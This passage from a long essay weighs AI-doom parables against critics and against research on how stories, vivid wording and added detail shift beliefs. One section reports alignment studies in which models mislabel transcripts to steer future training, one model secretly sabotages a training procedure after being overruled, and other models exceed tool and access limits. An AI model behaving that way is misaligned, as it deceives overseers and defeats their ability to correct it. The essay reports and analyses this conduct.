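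Barnett and colleagues answer that everything on the list is human behaviour, since Hitler, for example, was a real person. They conclude that the cases support a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. S.K. replied that some models also bring up spirals obsessively, which nobody can explain. S.K. added that Grok changed after its developer instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, so nobody had been trying to break it. Another reader thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because any being much more powerful than everyone else would be dangerous if it wanted different things. That may be true, but as someone pointed out in reply, it is a different argument from the one Yudkowsky and Soares make.

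All six cases show models doing things their developers didn't want. This supports the premise behind Mink, whether the models' drives are human or alien. But it doesn't show that the same models would pursue some strange goal at everyone's expense if they became more capable.

The essay's title calls the book's stories unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against them. But Barnett and colleagues also say the theory would "most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting, and if so, the lack of plots counts against it. S.K. answers that no existing model could take over or survive on its own, so none would gain anything by trying. MIRI says that to learn what a mind will pursue later, you have to watch it in strange and high-pressure situations, which suggests a fairer test. If models stayed honest in such situations year after year, that would be evidence against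 the theory.

AI failures would support the book's theory only if other theories didn't also predict them. One commenter cited a 1998 program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. The commenter argued that researchers knew training could go wrong in this way before MIRI existed, so MIRI deserves no special credit for predicting it.

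### Dragons, Sable and the single try

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Engineers can study and correct an AI while it is weak, but their methods must already work by the time it is strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between those two levels of power. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily conquer the world. They argue that people would have time to notice and fix problems with AIs that powerful, as they have with cars and planes.

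The supplement uses an analogy with dragons to answer people who expect slow progress. If you tried to enslave some unfriendly dragons, it wouldn't much matter how fast they grew up, because once mature they would "all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them safer.

That objection is too quick, because the dragon story does show that extra time might not help. A keeper who spends fifty years with young dragons may learn only how young dragons behave, and this point doesn't depend on dragons being real. But the story assumes that the dragons all mature together and that the young ones reveal little about the adults. If they matured one at a time, the keeper could learn from the first adult while the rest were still small. Barnett and colleagues think AI developers are more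 like a keeper in that situation. They say that between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI made its models much easier to control by releasing them, observing problems and patching them.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier tests to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus says they never make clear why they expect such a sharp division between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that could end the world. He suspects they expect intelligence to jump once it crosses some threshold, as human intelligence did when our brains grew several times larger than those of chimpanzees.

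Collier, who also takes the risk from superintelligence seriously, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should have defended what she calls fast takeoff, the idea that AI goes quickly and sharply from worse than humans at most mental tasks to better than them. Fast takeoff plays a major part in Sable's story, but she found only two sentences on it in the introduction and no defence of it anywhere. In reply to an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky said his arguments don't depend on it.

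He has a point, because even slow progress would eventually produce AI so capable that a mistake could kill everyone, and people would then be dealing with such AI for the first time. But he and Soares also claim that failure is almost certain. For that to be true, people would have to learn very little from earlier systems, which a sudden jump in capability would explain. Without such a jump, he and Soares need another explanation, and the story of Sable doesn't provide one, because they chose how fast Sable would improve.

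Kraus found other assumptions in the plot. At the start, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem that was unsolved when the book came out. Yet its developer does no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks. Sable then starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus thinks people would be much more alert by then. He also reads Sable's successes as a list of things to prevent, for example by securing laboratories and having other AI systems check its messages. The supplement's reply is that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus thinks assessing that claim would take a book of its own.

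A scenario like Sable's is a fair answer to someone who can't imagine how an AI could take over. But in this book the story does replace an argument, because it depicts a sudden leap in ability and an inattentive world, and readers get little reason to expect either. Collier advises anyone who wants the full case to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts.

### Do trained models have aims of their own?

The *Changing Lanes* review opens with a parable in which an adventurer asks a sage why a djinn must form desires before it can grant wishes, when a key can open a lock without wanting to. The sage only repeats that everyone will die. The reviewer thought chapter 3 of the book likewise failed to explain why capable AIs will want things. The chapter makes its case in about 2,500 words, and its main example is a robotaxi that must find its way to the airport in any city. The reviewer accepted that a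 flexible navigator would work better than a fixed list of turns, but saw no reason to say it wanted anything.

Kraus reads the chapter as making a more modest claim. On his account, when the authors say that a chess program "wants" to win, they mean only that it defends its pieces and sets traps. An AI that behaved this way could be dangerous without feeling any desire. The authors would still have to show that training produces aims that last from one task to the next and that an AI would protect from change.

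The reviewer later added a note saying that a new Anthropic report, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), suggested this might be starting to happen. The researchers asked models to label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instructions, some involving experiments meant to distress AI systems and others the surveillance of citizens. The models had to judge whether Sonnet had followed its instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

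Researchers told each model that developers would use the transcripts it labelled non-compliant to discourage such behaviour in future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When they said that developers would instead use the transcripts labelled compliant to discourage compliance, it was wrong only 3.3% of the time. The transcripts and the correct label had not changed. Some models explained their reasoning, and one wrote that the honest label would push future models towards "blindly obeying operators".

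These two figures are for Opus 4.8, though *Changing Lanes* quoted them as if they applied to the models in general. Claude Mythos Preview went from 85.6% to 16.7%. Under the original wording, models from other companies mislabelled between 1.1% and 14.4%. Lynch and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, because they chose subjects on which Claude models often take a moral stand.

Clearer instructions made a large difference. With a stricter definition of "non-compliant", Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time. Another version kept the looser definition but let models decline to answer, and Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. Lynch and colleagues consider these the clearest failures, because the model could have declined.

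This is good evidence that a model's answer can depend on how it expects the answer to be used, which the reviewer had doubted. It is weaker evidence for the book's claim about alien preferences, since opposing mass surveillance is a familiar human value that Anthropic would probably welcome. Anthropic didn't want a model that gave false labels to protect that value. Mink's makers also get an AI that does something they didn't intend, but this model's motive is easy for people to recognise.

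In another of the report's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked in a simulated laboratory that planned to remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. Gemini had objected, and the project's leader had overruled it. In one run, Gemini secretly replaced the procedure's data with zeros, so the training appeared to succeed but removed nothing. It admitted this only when the leader asked direct questions. Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Eleven other models intervened secretly once in 220 runs combined.

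MIRI's test requires strange, high-pressure situations like these, but the researchers were also looking for failures and had adjusted this scenario while trying it on Gemini and one other model. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output included a statement that it might be in a test. The results show that such behaviour can happen, but the frequencies are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

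Real incidents have so far looked more like excessive persistence than strange goals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as a model using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. The models went past a limit while doing a task, much as a chess program might exploit a loophole in the rules. That fits Kraus's modest sense of "wanting", but it isn't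 evidence of an aim that outlasts the task.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, examines this reasoning but relies only on the report, so it is not an independent test of the models. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they grow. A sudden change would make experience with earlier models of little use, like the keeper's years with the young dragons.

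## How much do stories change what people believe?

Writers of AI parables usually hope their stories will change minds, and some of their critics fear that they do. Psychologists have measured this effect since at least the 1990s, mostly with stories about health, crime and prejudice. On average, a story shifts people's questionnaire answers slightly toward the view it supports. It is less clear that stories do this better than plain messages with the same content, especially when the aim is to change what people think is true.

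### A murder at the mall

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, ran the best-known experiments on the subject. They gave people a true story called "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Readers then said how much they agreed with beliefs the story seemed to support, such as that malls are unsafe.

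Readers also rated 15 statements about how absorbed they had been, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", on a seven-point scale. Green and Brock called this absorption "transportation", a metaphor from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who comes home somewhat changed. Total scores could range from 15 to 105, and in the first three experiments they ranged from 31 to 99.

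In Green and Brock's first experiment, with 97 people, the more absorbed readers agreed more with the story's implied beliefs and thought better of its protagonists. In the second, with 69, the more absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes in the text. In a third, with 274, they again agreed more with the story's implied beliefs. Green and Brock also told some readers that a story was fact and others that it was fiction, but this generally didn't change how absorbed readers were or what they believed afterwards.

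The result about labels matters for parables because readers already know that a story about sparrows holding a meeting is fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares open their first parable by saying that nothing like it ever happened, and that warning may do little to limit the story's influence. However, the result comes from a realistic story about a murder at a mall, so it does not show what happens when the events are impossible, such as gods playing a board game for control of the Earth.

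People who already feared malls may have found Katie's story more absorbing, in which case absorption would accompany the belief without causing it. Green and Brock therefore tried to change how absorbed people were. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) describes how they asked some readers to take the part of a main character, as an actor would, and others to look for words too hard for a fourth grader. The acting instructions did not make readers more absorbed. Looking for hard words made readers clearly less absorbed only in the fourth experiment, which had 258 participants and used a different story. In that experiment, the readers who looked for hard words also agreed less with what the story implied.

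This is better evidence that absorption changes beliefs, but someone who is checking vocabulary may take in less of the plot. Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018), in *Empowering Stories*, described evidence of this kind as sparse and listed several failed attempts. They then tried a neater method, giving everyone the same story about a strong protagonist but showing some people a good review beforehand and others a bad one. The reviews affected how absorbed people became and how much they identified with the protagonist, which in turn affected how much control they felt over their own lives.

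### How a story might work on a reader

Absorption may change beliefs because the reader's attention, feelings and mental images all go to the story, which leaves little room for facts that contradict it. A woman absorbed in a shark film may not remember how few people sharks kill until she leaves the cinema. Absorption may also make imagined events feel a little like experience, and people form strong attitudes from experience. But readers do not completely forget the real world. In work by Tchernev and colleagues that Green and Appel describe, people who were more absorbed also thought more about themselves and the real world.

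Another explanation is that absorbed readers silently raise fewer objections, a habit psychologists call "counterarguing". Green and Brock drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read by default and have to make an effort to disbelieve it. Few readers want to make that effort in the middle of a good story. Ratcliff and Sun (2020) tested part of this idea in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They found that stories provoked less resistance than other messages, even when the storyteller obviously wanted to persuade.

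Lower resistance is not always an advantage for the author. Krause and Rucker (2020) found that people tend to process arguments less carefully when they are presented in a story. Their results suggest that a story helps when the arguments are weak, but that plain facts may work better when the arguments are strong. If this holds for arguments about AI, a parable could make a good case less persuasive and a poor case more persuasive. Readers can't tell how good the case is from how much they enjoyed the parable.

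Readers may also identify with a character, temporarily taking on the character's goals and point of view. Cohen and colleagues (2015) gave people a story in which two characters disagreed about demonstrations on an Israeli campus over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Readers who identified with the character they disagreed with became more moderate, while those who identified with the character they agreed with became more extreme. By that pattern, identifying with Klurl in "On Fleshling Safety" would make a sceptic more moderate and a reader who already agreed with him more extreme.

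A character who changes sides can be especially persuasive. When Huang and Green tested stories about COVID-19 vaccines with African American participants, a narrator who began as a sceptic and came to favour the vaccine was more persuasive than one who favoured it from the start. In Bostrom's fable, Pastus stays sure of himself throughout, so a reader who shares his impatience never sees a like-minded character change his mind.

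Finally, people may remember a claim and forget that it came from fiction. Appel and Richter (2007) pointed out that nobody had made a convincing case for a mental mechanism that keeps fictional information out of beliefs about the real world. Research on false claims suggests how people might forget the source. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior* (Lee and Albarracín, 2025) describes one account in which people store "the vaccine is not dangerous" as the idea of a dangerous vaccine plus a tag that marks it as false. If the tag fades, the idea remains and feels familiar. A fiction tag might fade in the same way. The story's influence would then grow with time, which psychologists call a sleeper effect.

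Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, because stories also influence people who have just learned that the stories are false. Green and Donahue (2011) told people who had just read a story that it was untrue, either because the author had lied or because of a publishing mistake. Readers thought badly of the lying author, but their attitudes still moved towards the views in the story. Marsh and Fazio (2006) warned readers that a story might contain errors, but readers still repeated its errors in a later test, such as naming St Petersburg as the capital of Russia.

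According to Gerrig and Prentice (1991), though, readers are more likely to adopt a story's general claims, such as that mental illness is contagious, than details that belong to its setting. Viewers of a political drama may pick up its view of politics without believing that its president is the real one. A parable's moral is a general claim, so it ought to be the part readers are most likely to keep, if they find it. Most of the acquaintances who read the sparrow fable for gallabytes did not find the moral. Strange and Leung (1999) told some participants that a story about a school dropout did not describe a typical case, but the story still changed what they thought about why students drop out.

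### The size of the effect

*The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (2014), by van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, was the first meta-analysis of research on absorption and combined 132 results from 76 articles. It reports correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between absorption and agreement with the story was 0.26 for beliefs, 0.31 for intentions and 0.44 for attitudes. The correlation between absorption and critical thoughts was −0.20, so more absorbed readers tended to have fewer critical thoughts.

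The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other:

0.26² ≈ 0.07

Differences in how absorbed readers are statistically account for about 7% of the differences in their beliefs and 4% of the differences in their critical thoughts. More absorbed readers object slightly less, but they still object.

Even 7% probably overstates what stories do. Van Laer and colleagues adjusted their figures upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires. The figures also compare more absorbed people with less absorbed people, not people who met the story with people who didn't. Some of the more absorbed people will have agreed with the story beforehand. One study that van Laer and colleagues discuss found that people who had already agreed to donate their organs were more absorbed in stories about organ donation.

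*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) reports a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs, from 37 results and 7,376 people. The correlation was 0.19 for attitudes (40 results, 7,132 people), 0.17 for intentions (28 results, 5,211 people) and 0.23 for behaviour, though this last figure comes from only five results and 978 people.

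A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in belief. Suppose you pick at random one person who has come across a story and one who has not. If the story had no effect, the first person would agree with its message more strongly than the second about 50 times in 100. With a correlation of 0.17, it would be about 60 times in 100, assuming two groups of equal size whose answers follow bell curves of the same width. A difference of this size may matter a lot to a health campaign that reaches a million people, but you can infer very little about what a particular woman thinks from knowing that she has read a story.

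In *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) found effects of a similar size for film, television and radio. They pooled 77 experiments with 24,380 people in 12 countries. In the 63 experiments that compared a story against either no message or an unrelated one, the story shifted beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations, attitudes by 0.28 and behaviour by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. On that scale, Braddock and Dillard's 0.17 is about 0.35. Effects tended to be smaller in the field than in laboratory or online experiments, so people who come across a parable while browsing a forum may well respond less than people who read it because a researcher asked them to.

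### Stories against plain messages

A writer deciding whether to open a chapter with a parable needs to know whether it would persuade readers more than making the same point in ordinary prose.

Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, found 14 experiments that compared a story with a non-narrative message and measured the results immediately and again later. Across all outcomes, the stories were ahead by 0.14 standard deviations immediately afterwards (2,834 people) and by 0.16 at the later measurement (2,459 people). The delay ranged from one to 180 days and averaged about two months. The advantage was small but lasting. It did not grow as would be expected if people gradually forgot that a claim came from a story and believed it more as a result.

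The advantage appeared in attitudes and intentions but not clearly in beliefs. A belief is about what is true, while an attitude is about how good or bad something is. For instance, a story might make a man feel better about cancer screening and plan to go, without changing his estimate of how well screening works. The table restates the main figures in terms of random pairs, as before.

| Comparison | Outcome | Story's lead, in standard deviations | Times in 100 that the person who got the story agrees more |
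|---|---|---|---|
| Story against no story (Braddock and Dillard) | Beliefs | 0.35 | 60 |
| Story against no message or an unrelated one (Rahmani and colleagues) | Beliefs | 0.32 | 59 |
| Story against plain message, at once (Oschatz and Marker) | All | 0.14 | 54 |
| The same, after a delay | All | 0.16 | 55 |
| The same, at once | Beliefs | 0.02 | 51 |
| The same, after a delay | Beliefs | 0.11 | 53 |

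Neither of the last two figures is distinguishable from zero. The estimate for beliefs after a delay has a wide plausible range, from −0.11 to 0.34, so stories could still have a moderate advantage that there were too few experiments to detect.

Most AI parables are both fictional and printed. Seven of Oschatz and Marker's 14 studies used fictional stories, whose advantage over plain messages was only 0.07 at once and 0.08 later, neither clearly above zero. True stories did little better, at 0.09 and 0.11. The evidence on print conflicts. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, pooled 25 studies with 9,330 people and found an overall correlation of 0.063, with a significant effect for stories in audio and video but not in print. In Oschatz and Marker's studies, printed stories had an advantage over plain messages of 0.23 at once and 0.18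 later, both significant, while audio and video stories had an advantage of 0.08 and 0.16. These contrasts come from separate sets of studies that may differ in other ways, and all but two of Oschatz and Marker's studies were about health. They therefore give little reason to think that print makes a parable less persuasive.

Rahmani and colleagues also examined 14 direct comparisons between stories and plain messages. The stories did slightly better on average, but the difference was not significant for any outcome. They suggested that stories' main advantage may be that people choose to watch them at all. That would support one reason Yudkowsky and Soares gave for their parables, that they lighten a heavy subject. Someone who would never open a paper on gradient descent might read about Mink. An experiment that gives everyone a text to read cannot detect this benefit, because participants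 don't choose whether to read it.

Statistics may influence beliefs more than stories do. Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, concluded that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. They argued that this is because statistics, beliefs and attitudes mainly involve thinking, while stories and intentions involve more feeling. Their conclusion agrees with Oschatz and Marker's that stories have no special power over beliefs, but contradicts theirs about attitudes. In a review of vaccination research, Lazić and Žeželj (2021) found that stories were more effective than statistics only about half the time, and usually by very little.

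In the AI debate, "a superintelligence would probably kill everyone" is a belief, approval of a treaty to stop AI development is an attitude, and a plan to write to a senator about it is an intention. If stories about AI work like stories about health, a parable could make readers more supportive of the treaty or more willing to write to the senator without making them think disaster is any more likely. That might satisfy a campaigner, but a writer who wanted readers to understand the danger would have less reason to be satisfied.

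### When *The X-Files* failed to persuade

Some stories have no measurable effect on the beliefs they seem to promote. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) showed people a 44-minute episode of the television series *The X-Files*, in which two investigators discover that a global elite plans to take over the United States with alien technology. The researchers expected viewers to become more inclined to believe in real-world conspiracies, but they found no such effect.

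In the first study, 37 people rated conspiracy claims after watching the episode, such as the claim that some groups secretly have extremely advanced military technology. Another 41 rated the claims before watching. Those who had already watched agreed slightly less, averaging 4.35 out of 7 against 4.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nera and colleagues then predicted that a larger study would confirm that watching lowered agreement. They had 166 people read a summary and watch the last eight minutes, and found no effect in either direction.

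Adornetti (2023), in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*, objected that nobody had measured the participants' beliefs beforehand, so the viewers may have been less conspiratorial to begin with. Nera and colleagues had assigned people to groups by the last digit of their phone numbers, which should even out such differences in a large sample, but they had only 78 participants. The second study is less open to this objection. It had roughly an 82% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, although it could have missed an effect of the size Braddock and Dillard found. When Nera and colleagues combined both studies, they found strong evidence against an increase in conspiracy beliefs.

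People who were already inclined towards conspiracy theories enjoyed the episode more. In the first study, they were also more likely to identify with Mulder, the believer, than with the sceptical Scully. In the second, they enjoyed the episode more because they found it more plausible and coherent. A story can therefore become popular among people who share its outlook without having converted any of them. This may partly explain the praise for AI parables on LessWrong, where many readers were already worried about AI.

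Nera and colleagues also describe an experiment by Slater and colleagues in which an episode of the police drama *Law and Order* increased support for the death penalty, but a film sympathetic to gay marriage did not increase support for it. Slater and colleagues thought this was because gay marriage was a very prominent issue in the United States at the time, which made opinions harder to change. If they were right, a parable about AI should have more effect on someone who has never considered the subject than on someone who has argued about it for years.

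### Changed beliefs and accurate beliefs

Nearly all of these experiments measure persuasion as movement towards the story's message, whether or not the message is true. "Murder at the Mall" was a true story, but one murder is almost no evidence of how dangerous malls are. A reader who became more afraid of shopping may well have ended up with less accurate beliefs, but would still have counted as persuaded on Green and Brock's questionnaire.

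Stories can teach people true things. Murphy and colleagues (2013) showed participants a fictional film that included facts about cervical cancer, and viewers who were more absorbed learned more of them. But the same process can teach mistakes, as it did with the capital of Russia. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that people picked up more false facts from lists than from stories, and that how absorbed they were made no difference. Green and Appel think absorption may matter more for what the events of a story imply than for what its characters state. A reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might check a factual claim about computer chips, yet still come away from Sable's story expecting AI to improve in a sudden leap, because the plot shows this without any character having to argue for it.

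Evidence is mixed on whether stories are good at correcting false beliefs, as they should be if they reliably made people more accurate. Sangalang and colleagues (2019) reduced false beliefs about natural tobacco products with stories, particularly ones with an emotional ending. Ecker and colleagues (2020) found no difference between corrections with and without a story, but their texts were under 150 words, which may be too short to absorb readers. In Huang and Wang's (2022) study of e-cigarettes, a plain correction worked better when it came from a social media contact, while a story had more effect on attitudes when it came from the site's algorithm.

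Lee and Albarracín call the research on corrections told as stories inconclusive. They point out that the favourable studies often compared a story that corrected a mistake with no correction at all. Such a comparison cannot show whether people responded to the story or to being told the truth.

A researcher could test whether AI parables make readers' beliefs more accurate by asking readers to predict something with a known answer. Some people would read about Mink, and others would read the same argument without the story. Everyone would then guess how often AI models in published tests had mislabelled transcripts or intervened without permission. If the people who read about Mink guessed closer to the real figures, the story would have improved their beliefs as well as changed them. This method could not test beliefs about what a superintelligence would do, because there are no results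 to compare them with.

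## How much should a reader discount a vivid story?

A story about AI can make a disaster seem more likely without containing any evidence that it is. Its wording may be vivid, readers may picture the disaster as they read, and the plot may supply details that make the disaster easy to explain. Psychologists have studied these effects separately and found that vivid wording does surprisingly little on its own, so a reader who wants to correct for a story's influence should worry more about the other two.

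### Vivid wording

Vivid messages use detail that is concrete, emotional or easy to picture, such as a photograph of one hungry child instead of a table of figures. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness on persuasion was "weak if existent at all", although most people expect vivid messages to be persuasive. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, quote that verdict and describe two later experiments in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, even though the vivid messages changed their attitudes no more. Someone who finds a parable striking may likewise overestimate how many minds it will change.

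Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 people. Vivid versions of a message shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. If you picked one person at random who got the vivid version and one who didn't, the first would have the more favourable attitude about 59 times in 100. Without the most extreme results, the shifts fell to 0.17 and 0.22, and the first person would have the more favourable attitude about 55 times in 100.

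Even these figures may be too high for stories about disasters, because vividness changed attitudes less when the topic was negative. In one experiment, a recorded editorial persuaded listeners less in a concrete version than in an abstract one, and the researchers thought the vivid material had distracted them from the message. The pooled experiments also measured attitudes and intentions, not estimates of probability. These findings give a reader little reason to think that colourful prose alone has raised her estimate of the danger from AI.

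### Picturing the event

There is better evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's record.

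Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined event, but explaining it had no effect beyond that of imagining it. He attributed the results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. The habit is usually sensible, since common events tend to be easy to recall. It misleads people when an event is easy to recall for some other reason, such as an experimenter's instructions or a novelist's plot.

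Explaining how an event might happen can make it seem more likely, even to people who know it is hypothetical. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 study in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have killed himself, or given money to the Peace Corps. Afterwards they thought the patient more likely to do it, although they knew the event was hypothetical. Readers of a parable, who also know that its events are hypothetical, are in much the same position.

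Repetition can strengthen the effect. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students list people they knew, places they had been and ordinary objects. A computer combined these at random, and the students imagined meeting that person in that place with that object within the next five years. Some meetings had to be pleasant, some unpleasant and some neutral. On the final day, the students imagined half of them once and half four times, then rated how plausible each one was from 1 to 5.

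| Kind of meeting | Imagined once | Imagined four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The change for neutral meetings could easily have been due to chance. Students whose ratings rose most also tended to report the largest increases in emotional arousal. This suggests that someone who rereads a frightening parable, or reads several with the same plot, may find its ending more plausible without having learned anything new. However, the students were imagining encounters with people they knew, and half a point on a five-point scale can't be converted into a probability.

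Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) connects the direction of the effect, as its title suggests, with how easy the disease is to picture. A superintelligence is hard to picture, so a reader who tries and fails may put the risk too low, although difficulty in picturing it is no better evidence about the risk than ease would be.

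As a precaution, a reader can write down her estimate of the risk before reading the story. If her estimate is higher afterwards, she can ask what she learned that justifies the increase.

### Added detail

In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published an experiment about a woman named Linda. They gave people a sketch of her personality that made her sound like a feminist and not at all like a bank teller. Many people then judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone is called the conjunction fallacy. When the researchers left out the sketch and said only that Linda was 31, almost everybody avoided the mistake.

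Stories often produce the same error by adding a cause. Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 245 students and on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance of an event in 1983, and another estimated the chance of the same event together with a likely cause.

| Outcome | Cause added | Who estimated | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
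|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The forecasters thought a diplomatic break with an invasion more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason at all.

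Adding a motive can also make a story seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive importer with a smuggling conviction, and asked students to rank the likelihood of several conclusions the police might reach about him. Some students read that he had killed an employee, and 23% of them ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. Others read that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50% of them ranked that as more likely than drug addiction. The longer version must be less probable, because it excludes murders for revenge or in self-defence, but it explains why he would do it. AI stories often include a motive too, such as a machine killing people because they might switch it off.

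Some psychologists think that people in these experiments took the word "probable" loosely, as in ordinary speech, and people do make the mistake less often when they think in numbers of cases instead of probabilities. But Tversky and Kahneman also found the mistake when people chose which sequence of dice rolls to bet on, a task that did not use the word. They then showed 88 students two arguments about the bet, one of which explained that whenever the longer sequence came up, the shorter one inside it must have come up too. 76% of the students chose that argument as correct. People can often see the mistake once someone points out that one event contains the other.

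The arithmetic of a plot is simple. Suppose a story has five steps. An AI system develops an aim that its makers did not intend, hides it, copies itself to other computers, earns money there, and goes unnoticed for a year. A reader might find each step 80% likely, given the steps before it. The chance of the whole story is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A story can be unlikely even when every step in it seems likely. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Readers tend to miss this because they meet the steps one at a time and judge each by whether it follows from the last. Tversky and Kahneman similarly observed that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are to happen together.

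### One route among many

It is easy to take this arithmetic too far. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario, published in 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research. In the darker of its two endings, they replace humanity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, compared its appeal to that of the Linda problem and complained that it gave no serious analysis of alternatives. He then supposed that it depended on eight developments, each with a 5% chance, which he called generous:

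0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

That is about 4 in 100 billion, and Marcus concluded that the ending had a chance "indistinguishable from zero".

Marcus assumed for simplicity that the eight developments were independent, meaning that none of them made any other more likely. But a system that is very good at AI research would make a better system easier to build. If the first development had a 5% chance and each of the others had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all eight would be about 1 in 2,600, which is ten million times his estimate. The estimate also has to change as events unfold. Marcus doubted that AI agents would soon contribute much to AI research, and they now do. Once a 5% step has happened, the chance of the whole chain is 20 times what it was.

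The calculation has another limit, which is that it applies to one sequence of events. Any detailed account of the next ten years is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, including an account in which everything goes well. Usually a reader cares about the outcome, and there may be many ways to reach it. A homeowner who hears about a burglar who climbed a drainpipe and squeezed through a bathroom window can reasonably think this very unlikely to happen to her. But suppose there are ten ways into her house, each with a 3% chance of being used in the next few years, independently of the rest. The chance that a burglar uses at least one of them is

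1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

She would be right to ignore the drainpipe and wrong to leave the house unlocked.

According to Tversky and Kahneman, people who judge probability by imagining scenarios favour an outcome that needs a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. A story can therefore lead a reader both to overestimate the probability of its plot and to underestimate the general danger. The forecasters in Istanbul may have done both. Their estimates were inconsistent, but they could have fixed this either by lowering the 0.47% or by raising the 0.14%. Perhaps the lower figure was less accurate because the forecasters who had to think of causes themselves had forgotten about Poland.

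Adding routes to an AI takeover cannot make it more likely than a step they all depend on. Suppose every route requires a system with aims its makers did not intend, and a reader gives that a 10% chance. The chance of a takeover then cannot exceed 10%, however many routes a writer invents. The reader should spend her time on that step instead of on the pandemic or the robot factories that come later in the story.

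### What a story adds to the odds

We can measure how much an observation supports a claim by its likelihood ratio. This is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. To use it, write the probability as odds and multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

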